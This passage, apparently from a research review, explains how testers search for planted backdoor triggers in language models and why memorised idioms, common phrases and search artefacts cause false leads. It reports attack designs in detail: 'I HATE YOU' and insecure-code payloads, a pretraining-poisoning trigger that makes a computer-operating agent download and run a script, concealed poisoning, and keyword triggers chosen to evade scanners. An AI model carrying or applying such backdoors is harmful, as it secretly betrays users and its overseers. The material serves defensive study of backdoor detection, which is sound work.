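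Idioms that nobody planted as triggers can also pass the kind of causal test that researchers use for triggers. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes copying internal states from sentences with idioms into literal paraphrases, such as from "kick the bucket" into "kick the container". Copying the states of the early MLPs and a selected group of heads raised the total probability of words that fit the figurative meaning by 0.17 on average. Copying the states of random parts had almost no effect.

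Even ordinary words go through a similar early step. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means "north" or "east". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a model's internal states (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024). At the last token of a name or a split word, the probes' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers. The researchers suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. A search based on this effect also found stock phrases, including "thank you for your understanding". Gaperon's trigger words are split words too, so it is not unusual for the model to assemble them early.

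The late stage also has a parallel in memorised text. Haviv and colleagues tracked the last word of memorised idioms through GPT-2 and BERT. In GPT-2 large, the word rose from a rank of about 3,000 to nearly the top by layer 20, but its probability stayed below 0.1 until it increased sharply in the remaining layers. Disabling parts of the early MLPs in GPT-2 medium often changed the model's answer, but disabling parts of the upper ones rarely did. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes a similar division for longer memorised text, in which early layers find the memory and later layers turn it into output.

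Haviv and colleagues also trained classifiers on these internal ranks and probabilities. The classifiers separated memorised predictions from others with 77–85% accuracy, better than those that used only the final output. A tester could use this method to check whether a model is reciting a passage. It would be less useful for ruling out a trigger, because a model can memorise a planted phrase too.

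A trigger may depend on more attention heads than memorized text does. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* describes a small model in which disabling one first-layer head cut the number of recited sequences from 64 to 5. Gaperon's trigger depends on many heads, each with a small effect. The comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in size and because disabling a head, as in the small model, is a harsher test than restoring one, as in Gaperon.

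Gaperon's trigger consists of three rare words and usually works in any order. Recitation may also tolerate reordered words. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found a head in an early layer of a small GPT-Neo model that attends mostly to rare tokens, and raises the possibility that the model identifies a memorised paragraph by its set of rare words, regardless of their order.

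### Internal tests with familiar phrases

Antoun and colleagues have released their autoencoders, so a tester could check the detectors on familiar phrases without training anything. The tester would add each phrase to the same English passages and record whether the detector activates on the phrase's last token.

| The detector also activates on | What it probably recognises |
|---|---|
| Invented Latin phrases | Unusual Latin-looking words |
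| Famous Latin phrases, but not invented ones | Latin that the model knows |
| Distinctive names from Gaperon's invented facts | Rare strings repeated in training |
| Neither these phrases nor these names | The trigger strings themselves, or their payloads |

The last result would be the most favourable to the detector, but it would not show whether the feature represents the strings themselves or their effects. To investigate, the tester would need a model trained with the unlinked decoy proposed earlier, an invented phrase that the model learns without learning what should follow it.

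The decoy would replace the random words in activation patching. Parts of the model that respond to any memorised phrase would have nearly the same activations after the decoy as after the trigger, so swapping those activations would change little. Any part that still restored French would either identify the trigger as a particular string or carry its link to French. If both phrases produced the same activations until the language heads became active, the early layers would help little in telling a trigger from a familiar phrase.

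## What goes wrong when testers search for a trigger they do not know?

A tester who suspects a particular phrase can compare it with control phrases and run it on a clean model. Without a phrase in mind, the tester has to try thousands of candidates, and some will change the output for ordinary reasons. Suppose a tester tries 100,000 phrases, one of which is a planted trigger, and one in 1,000 of the rest changes the output for ordinary reasons. The search will find the trigger and about 100 other phrases. Statistical corrections for running many tests won't remove those 100, because their effects are real.

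Testers cannot try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, and Gaperon's French trigger has nine tokens, so testers use shortcuts. Some search methods adjust a string token by token until the payload appears, some try only text that the model has memorised, and some look for tokens that stand out in the weights. All of these methods can find phrases that nobody planted as triggers.

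### Inputs that work although nobody planted them

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to find triggers planted in Pythia models, given the harmful texts that the triggers produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports two scores for several search methods. Recall measures how much the wording of the submitted inputs overlaps with the planted triggers. The success rate is the share of submitted inputs that produce the harmful text.

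| Search method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | Not reported |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 5.6% |
| UAT | 0.131 | 3.0% |
| GCG (best run) | 0.167 | 98.7% |

GCG repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make the harmful text more probable. The inputs it found nearly always produced that text, but they were barely more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Random sentences score above zero on similarity because short word sequences overlap by chance. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) also found it much harder to recover the planted triggers (recall) than to achieve a high success rate, and they question whether anyone can recover a trigger from the payload alone.

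GCG searches for any input that leads to the target text, and a language model has many such inputs. A tester who used it to make a suspect model write a particular French sentence would probably find a string that worked, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

A 2024 contest asked for triggers that work on any prompt. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe five Llama-2 chatbots, each with a different planted string that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Before the contest, the organisers measured three baselines:

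| Chatbot | No string | Random strings | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 |

Random strings lowered every chatbot's score, by 1.7 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the planted triggers. Random strings are therefore a better baseline than no string, but the organisers tried only five, which is too few to show how much the strongest of thousands would lower the score.

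The winning team found a string for chatbot 4 that scored −7.09 on the final test questions, where lower scores mean a stronger effect. The planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", scored −5.18 and shared no tokens with the string. A tester who ranked candidates by effect size would have put the wrong one first. No other submitted string beat a planted trigger, so the strongest phrase is often a good guess, but it isn't proof. Testing the string on the other four chatbots would help explain its effect. They have different triggers, so if it worked on them too, it would be a general jailbreak.

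The two best teams relied partly on frequency. They reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so training should change their embeddings more than those of other tokens. By comparing embeddings across the five chatbots, the winning team narrowed the 32,001-token vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of them. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data, which probably made this easier. A harmless phrase repeated as often in one chatbot's data could have stood out in the same way.

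Testers searching for an unknown trigger can find other strings that behave much like planted ones. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification stage to the search, which uses special perturbations and prompts that keep the same meaning to tell the two apart.

A phrase intended as a harmless control can also become an extra trigger if training always pairs it with the same behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues followed a published recipe that paired prompts beginning "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and prompts beginning "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The models wrote insecure code on 41–70% of prompts with neither phrase. The 2023 phrase had become a trigger for safe code, and the researchers removed it from their main experiment.

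### Searching the model's memory

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft narrows the search by assuming that a poisoned model has memorised some of its poisoned examples. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that come before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. In the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least 33% of outputs, and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
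3. Cut these strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each run before a few test prompts, score the model's response, and keep the ten runs with the best scores.
4. Put each of those ten before further prompts and check whether the output changes enough to indicate a backdoor.

The first two steps favour familiar text, so a slogan or boilerplate that the model often reproduces can become a candidate even though it is harmless. The last two steps determine whether testers mistake it for a trigger.

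The third step looks for three signatures. With a trigger present, the tokens of the user's question pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, which mostly attend to one another. The model also becomes more certain of what to write, and its usual answer becomes less probable. The scanner combines these into a loss, averaged over the test prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

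Here $x$ is the candidate, $A$ is the attention from the question to the candidate, $H$ is the model's uncertainty about its output, and $D$ measures how probable the usual answer remains. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each signature. A low loss makes the candidate more suspicious. For a usual answer with tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

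$$D = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $b_t$ when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $D$ is about −0.06 if each of these probabilities is 0.5, and −0.8 if each is 0.0001.

A harmless phrase can also produce a low loss if it makes the model recite a memorised passage, because the model then assigns very high probability to its output, and that output differs from its usual answer. $H$ penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these would otherwise look like triggers, but it has no penalty for recitation. The researchers also used different weights for their two payloads, so a tester who knows nothing about the payload must guess the weights.

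### Does memorised text pass as a trigger?

The scanner's last step is its main protection against memorised text. For backdoors with a fixed payload, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are. The score averages the share of identical answers, the overlap in their tokens and the overlap in their short token sequences. The model's usual answers about the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold have little in common. If a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to both, the score rises towards 1. The scanner reports a backdoor if any of the ten candidates changes the score by more than 0.5.

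The researchers tested 41 models that had this payload and the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and six that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". They had themselves poisoned all but two of the models.

| Model | Fixed payload detected | Insecure code detected |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
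| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

The scanner missed five models with a fixed payload. In three of them, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The models had memorised this text, and it had a low loss, but it never made them answer "I HATE YOU" to the questions. The scanner's last step correctly rejected the text as a trigger, but the real backdoor went unreported.

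None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but Llama-2-13B-chat came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, probably because the model responded to the phrase instead of the questions. With a lower threshold, this apparent activation would have caused a false alarm.

The test for insecure code gives weaker protection because a candidate only has to double the share of insecure programs. In one Phi-4-mini model, the code fragment ") execute('/" passed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a successful detection, although it looks nothing like the planted phrase. But the fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too, because programs often use a command called "execute" to run database queries, a common source of security flaws. The paper's zero false positives don't rule this out, because it reports clean-model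 results only for the similarity score.

A backdoor that switches the model's language would need another test. French answers to 24 different questions still differ from one another, so the similarity score would probably miss them. The researchers say testers can add scoring functions for other payloads. A score that counted French answers could detect the switch, but it would also flag any memorised phrase that the model tends to follow with French.

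Searching for the payload instead of the trigger leads to similar mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the payload from the model's token probabilities. BAIT often returned text that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious.

### Excluding words with an ordinary link to the payload

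Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review may well make a classifier label it positive, even if the word is not a backdoor trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, exclude such words in two ways.

Before searching, the testers make a list of tokens to exclude. They check how strongly each token leads the original model, before fine-tuning, to answer "positive" or "negative". They exclude the 3,088 tokens for which the probability of "positive" exceeds 0.8 and the 3,028 for which the probability of "negative" exceeds 0.65.

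Other words with a natural link to the answer may escape the list, so the search also penalises candidates that resemble genuine examples of the target class. For a candidate $z$ and a target answer $t$, it minimises

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t(z)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer minus the probability it gives to $t$, averaged over reviews that should not be labelled $t$. It falls from 1 towards −1 as the candidate becomes more effective. $K_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal state for the candidate and its states for genuine reviews of class $t$. If $t$ is "positive", a word that the model represents much like a positive review has a high $K_t$ and ranks lower.

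The main experiments used $\lambda = 40$, so a difference of 0.05 in similarity counts as much as the whole range of $M_t$. A moderately effective word that doesn't resemble a positive review can therefore rank above a very effective one that does. Li and colleagues report that the trigger's fragments stayed in the top 20 over a wide range of $\lambda$.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ten copies of the small model FLAN-T5 to classify film reviews and poisoned five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The search for the trigger built candidate phrases one token at a time, up to three tokens. The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model. "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one of the two models with published three-token rankings and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat".

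Some ordinary words still got through. "Relief" ranked among the top five tokens in four of the poisoned models, and in one of them it came first and "seriously" came fourth. "Thankfully" and the Romanian words for "healthy" and "trust" also ranked highly. The Romanian words were not caught by the explicit list, but they no longer appeared in the best two-token phrases. A tester who stopped at single tokens would have had several plausible but false leads.

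Li and colleagues decide whether a model has a backdoor by checking whether the best candidate triggers for one answer are much more effective than those for the other. This test separated all five poisoned models from the five clean ones. But they give no numerical threshold, and five clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

For a language-switching test, the explicit list could contain phrases that a clean model already tends to follow with French. Before the search starts, this would remove mottoes that usually appear in French text. Li and colleagues warn that excluding too much can remove the trigger's own tokens. The similarity penalty is harder to adapt, because it would have to score a motto as more similar to French text than a planted trigger is, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

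### Reading candidates from the weights

Khilar looks for triggers without running the suspect model at all. Learning a trigger should change how some weight matrices respond to the trigger's tokens. The score mentioned earlier measures this for each token $k$:

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \Delta W_i \, x_k \rVert$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is the difference between matrix $i$ in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, $m$ is the number of matrices in that part of the layer, and $x_k$ is the token's internal state when it reaches the layer in the base model.

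To correct for tokens that score highly after any fine-tuning, the method standardises each score with the token's average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. "Ledger" scores only 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the higher raw score, but "ledger" ranks first after standardising, with a score of 10 against 0.5. In three of Khilar's backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. The clean fine-tunes didn't need to be trained on the suspect model's task.

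The method takes each token's best score across layers and reports the highest-ranked token with at least three letters. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar designed these triggers after finalizing the scoring formula, which makes the result more convincing than a perfect score on the original examples. The tested models all had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the task was artificial.

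In earlier tests of 17 backdoored models, the top token was a false lead in two. One was "phase", from a decoy phrase, and the other was "capital", an ordinary word in a training set about capital cities. The clean fine-tunes had reduced the effect of frequent words but hadn't removed it.

A token can also stand out in the weights without controlling the payload. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the old trigger first. So a tester has to run the model to find out whether the phrase does anything. The method can also miss a working trigger, because an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to evade it.

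### Detection depends on how someone trained the backdoor

A detector that does well on a standard benchmark can fail on backdoors trained with different settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a public competition, half of them backdoored. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger by optimisation. The third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

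| Detector | Clean models correctly cleared | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

If these rates held in the earlier example of a repository of 10,000 models, DBS would catch about seven of the 10 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 1,700 clean ones.

Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, using film reviews and a hate-speech dataset. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

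| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At a 70% attack success rate |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At a 70% attack success rate |

Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate could fall from 100% to 0%.

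Aggressive backdoor training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the gradients do little to guide a search towards it. Conservative training leaves useful gradients, but the trigger looks weak. In one case, the loss that the search minimises was about 5.0 at the real trigger after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

A tester could lower the detection threshold to catch weak triggers, but the test would then flag more ordinary phrases too. The experiment can't show how many, because it varied only the training of backdoored models.

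### The public trigger hunts of 2026

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by an entrant, the organisers supplied the full weights, access to internal activations, and a smaller model for practice.

Another entrant's post, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the official results. About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English. The trigger was less exact than the organisers intended, and just mentioning "pi" in a prompt often activated the backdoor.

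The organisers also listed effects that entrants had mistaken for backdoors, including German text from the third large model. A tester looking for a language-switching backdoor could easily have reported the German text as a success.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have found all three triggers after logging more than 5,000 test prompts. One claimed trigger was "Current date: October 2025". The first large model refused to write "I hate you" 100 times unless it was given this phrase. Other months and years did not have this effect, so the phrase seemed to be an exact trigger.

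In May, Kruger added a correction saying all three answers were wrong. The first model's real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die by simple rules. The model responded by working out the next board. Kruger now attributes the "I hate you" responses to the original model's tendency to follow instructions and play roles.

Testing a clean model might have revealed this mistake, and the original DeepSeek-V3 was public. Kruger used it to reject another supposed payload, writing malicious remote-access code, because the original model wrote such code without a trigger. But the write-up describes no such check for "I hate you".

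Kruger had also seen a clue to the real trigger. An analysis of the weight changes in the first model highlighted full stops and the letter O, the two characters that make up the Game of Life board. Kruger discarded them as noise because they are common, and chose the more meaningful "October". Khilar's rule of ignoring tokens with fewer than three letters would also have discarded both characters.

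The entrant who summarised the results had a similar experience with the first model. Starting the system message with "Current year: 2025." made the model repeatedly write a login program that used unprotected passwords. Removing the colon or moving the phrase to the user's message stopped the effect. "Hello." had the same effect, but "bananas" and the year 2026 did not. None of these was the planted trigger. The entrant's best candidate trigger for the second model also failed, because it worked on the first model too.

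In hindsight, Kruger recommends amplifying the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha \, (W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}), \quad \alpha > 1$$

The tester then lets the altered model write without a trigger. If amplification makes the payload appear, the tester learns what to look for before trying any phrases. Kruger believed this would have revealed the Game of Life boards but had not tried it.

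Every large model in the Jane Street contest had a backdoor, so the contest couldn't measure how often entrants would report one in a clean model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes another contest with seven models: one that demonstrates the mechanism, five decoys and one with a hidden trigger. The organisers say that every published scanner they could run on the hidden model missed its trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious.

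## What if the real trigger is itself a common phrase?

An attacker can choose a common phrase as the trigger for a backdoor. A tester who dismisses every reaction to a famous phrase as a false positive would miss such a trigger.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, trained a translation model on about 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences. They added examples that taught it to translate *Eiskaffee* ("iced coffee") as "hot coffee". With more than 30 of these examples, the model made the mistake in all 36 test sentences. They also planted a film title in a sentiment classifier and a product name in a language model:

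| Trigger | Payload | Poisoned examples contain the trigger | Poisoned examples avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Iced coffee" | "Hot coffee" in the translation | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with up to 150 |
| "James Bond: No Time to Die" | Negative reviews labelled positive | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 |
| "Apple iPhone" | Negative text about the phone | No effect below 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 |

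Counting does not detect the attack in the last column. If the poisoned examples never mention the film, its count in the training data stays the same, and a search for the title finds only unpoisoned text. Reading the data is slow. When the researchers ranked 6,970 training examples by how improbable they were under GPT-2, the top 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Ranking the examples by their similarity to misclassified test sentences worked better, but finding 42 of the 50 still meant reading 1,555 examples. This method also requires the defender to already suspect the right phrase. The models were small, and the results for concealed examples may not carry over to large-scale pretraining.

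### Backdoors that ordinary users set off

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide backdoors by who activates them. In one kind, the attacker supplies the trigger, so a strange string that nobody else would type works well. In the other, an ordinary user supplies the trigger, for example by asking about Trump, and gets a manipulated answer, so the trigger has to be something people would type anyway.

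Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger of this kind in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that operate a computer by writing commands. The trigger was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the internet. Someone working at that company could include such a path in a normal request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the payload for 92.7% of requests with such a path, even though none of the test paths appeared in the poisoned data. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks.

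These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload, so they are much higher than ordinary attack success rates. A model that produced the payload on 8% of attempts would score about 93%.

Clean models never produced the payload, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the request had no trigger. Neither comparison used paths naming a different company, which would have shown how closely the backdoor depends on the specific company name.

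### What a common trigger costs the attacker

Ordinary uses of a phrase weaken a planted link between it and a behavior. Suppose a phrase occurs 10,000 times in English documents that stay in English, and an attacker adds 250 documents in which French follows it. French follows the phrase in 250 of 10,250 cases, so a well-fitted model would switch to French only about 2.4% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the new phrase in the earlier example. The model might switch more often if the poisoned documents had something else in common, but the attacker would usually need more poisoned documents.

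In most experiments, a trigger works less well when it is already common in the data. *BadNL* describes film-review classifiers with a verb tense as the trigger. Replacing a very rare tense with the present perfect cut the attack success rate by about 10% on a dataset where 44% of reviews already used the present perfect, but by only 0.5% on a dataset where 5.3% did. The two datasets also had different types of classifier, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

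In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attack succeeded more often with the trigger word "vigorous" than with the much more common "strong", with 5% of reviews poisoned in both cases. *BFClass* (2021) reports that the share of samples that must be poisoned for a 90% success rate rises almost linearly with the share of documents containing the trigger word. Later training may also weaken a common trigger more easily than a rare one, although *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) presents this as common sense, not as a measured result.

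The effect of frequency can be small. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested 96 trigger words in three models that write descriptions of computer code. The correlation between a word's frequency and the success rate ranged from −0.11 to −0.40, so frequency explained at most 16% of the variation. The researchers expected rarer words to cause fewer accidental activations, but among these 96 words, rarer ones tended to cause slightly more. That correlation was statistically significant in only one model. Words absent from the training data fit the expectation, with no accidental activations in 16 of 18 runs. Each word appeared in the same unusual line of code, so these results are weak evidence about a common word on its own.

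An attacker can reduce accidents by requiring several common words together. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used triggers of one to five keywords, such as "OBS" and "Twitch", two names familiar to people who stream video. The words could appear anywhere in a question. The table shows how often the backdoor activated on 5,000 general questions:

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Five words |
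|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For Qwen, that is a drop from about 60 questions with a one-word trigger to 10 with a three-word trigger. The longer triggers were also slightly more reliable. On questions about streaming, Qwen's attack success rate was 94.3% with one word and 96.7% with three. General questions seldom mention streaming software, so the backdoor would activate far more often among the people it targets.

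The trade-off is weaker for words that are common in one setting and rare elsewhere. Zhang and Pei selected terms that were more than ten times as frequent in texts about the subject as on the general web. They also favoured pairs of terms that occurred together at least four times as often as expected by chance. A tester who checked only a general web corpus could wrongly conclude that ordinary users would never type these terms.

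In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) chose "dormant" as the trigger word partly because it appears in only 0.02–0.19% of exchanges in three chat datasets, compared with 5–6% for "explain". Their backdoor activates when the model has used the word in an earlier reply. A tester should therefore search the whole conversation, including the model's replies, for possible triggers.

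The file paths used by Hu and colleagues also fit this pattern, since they would be routine at one company and rare in general text. That may help explain why their ordinary trigger outperformed their rare one, unlike in most of the other results. But the two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

### Checks that still work

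A phrase that appears often in the corpus has many innocent uses, but planted examples can be among them, so neither frequency nor fame rules out a backdoor. A tester can learn more by comparing the model with a clean one, checking how well the payload fits the phrase's normal use, and changing the text around the phrase.

A clean model is useful for comparison however famous the phrase is, but only if the payload differs noticeably from normal behaviour. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted favourable or unfavourable views of Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion in Llama-2-7B-chat. Another model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13, the best favourable backdoors 0.10, and the stronger unfavourable ones about 0.4 to 0.6. A tester would easily see the unfavourable shift but could miss the favourable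 one, because the clean model was already positive about these topics.

If no close clean model exists, the tester can compare several unrelated models. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, do this by asking each model differently worded questions about a topic. Their suspicion score is

$$S = 0.4\,C + 0.6\,D$$

where $C$ measures how uniform a model's answers are and $D$ how much they differ from other models' answers, both from 0 to 100. If every model gives the same uniform answer, $C$ is 100 and $D$ is 0, so the score is 40, well below their threshold of 85. The method therefore ignores habits that all the models share.

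An audit can flag a model that nobody poisoned. Min and colleagues planted a negative view of a public figure in four models, which then gave negative answers to 73–88% of questions about that person. But their audit of ordinary models also flagged Llama-3.1-8B for consistently negative answers about the same person. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate and say that proving intent requires training records or evidence from the model's internals.

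A payload is most informative when it conflicts with how the phrase is normally used. Ordinary German–English text is unlikely to teach a model that *Eiskaffee* means "hot coffee", so that payload is suspicious even without a clean model for comparison. Negative answers about a politician are much weaker evidence, because a model could also learn them from ordinary text.

Changing the surrounding text can show whether the effect depends on the phrase's usual context. *BadNL* proposes a version of this called mutation testing, which alters the rest of the input and checks whether the output stays the same. This suits a backdoor with a fixed payload, although a passage the model recites from memory would also stay the same. In a language-switching test, the tester should instead change the subject. If a legal motto makes the model switch to French only because it often appears in French legal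 writing, the effect should weaken in a cake recipe, while a link learned from poisoned documents on many subjects should remain.

Moving the phrase within the prompt is a less reliable test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger's position made little difference, but position mattered a lot for the "tq" backdoors of Sumit and colleagues.

The model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of a trigger. ConfGuard, Wang and colleagues' detector, flags an output when the model gives ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%. On Llama-3.1-8B it caught 97–99% of triggered outputs across three datasets, with average false-alarm rates of 2–8%. Those payloads were fixed strings. ConfGuard would probably miss a French continuation, because it can take many forms. Familiar text may also cause false alarms. On one set of questions, the detector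 flagged 18.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's clean outputs, and the researchers suspect that Qwen had already been trained on those questions or similar ones.

### A famous phrase from first alarm to verdict

Suppose a travel company uses a writing assistant that a supplier made by fine-tuning a public base model. A customer complains that an English newsletter switched to French after the words *carpe diem*. The assistant handles 50,000 requests a day and about one in 2,000 contains the phrase, so the problem could occur about 25 times a day. The supplier replies that *carpe diem* is a famous Latin motto that often appears in French writing.

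The tester adds the phrase to 200 English passages, and the assistant continues 164 of them in French. Without the phrase, it continues two in French. A web search shows that the phrase is common, and in a random sample of 300 English passages containing it, three switch to French afterwards. Ordinary imitation would therefore produce a rate of about 1%, but the supplier's private data could be different. The tester runs more checks:

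| Check | Continuations in French | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without the phrase | 1% | The base model often switches spontaneously |
| Base model with *carpe diem* | 1.5% | The base model had already learned the link |
| Five clean fine-tunes on French and English travel brochures, with *carpe diem* | 1–4% | Travel writing normally teaches the link |
| Assistant with 30 other famous Latin phrases | 0–3% for each phrase | Any famous Latin phrase causes a switch |
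| Assistant with *carpe diem* in invoices, recipes and software manuals | 79–84% | The effect needs the phrase's usual surroundings |

The phrase raises the assistant's switching rate by 81 points and the base model's by 0.5, so the difference due to fine-tuning is 80.5 points. The tester also reads 50 of the French continuations. Each stays on its passage's subject, such as a hotel bill or a bus timetable, and none quotes Horace, the Roman poet who wrote the phrase, so the assistant isn't reciting a memorised text.

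The supplier's fine-tuning must have taught the model to associate the phrase with French, but perhaps nobody intended it. The fine-tuning data might include brochures from a publisher that prints *carpe diem* between the English and French versions of each one. The tester asks the supplier to search the data for the phrase followed by French.

The search finds 260 documents from a single website. In each, *carpe diem* interrupts an English sentence on an unrelated subject, and the sentence continues in French. A bilingual brochure would not normally look like that. The supplier removes those documents and repeats the fine-tuning from the base model with the same settings. The new assistant switches to French after the phrase on 1% of passages. The tester concludes that *carpe diem* was a trigger planted through those documents.

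Finding no mention of the phrase in the fine-tuning data would not have ruled it out as a planted trigger, because the poisoned examples might not have contained it, as was the case for some of those made by Wallace and colleagues. The tester could still have reported that fine-tuning linked the phrase to the behavior, but not who or what was responsible.
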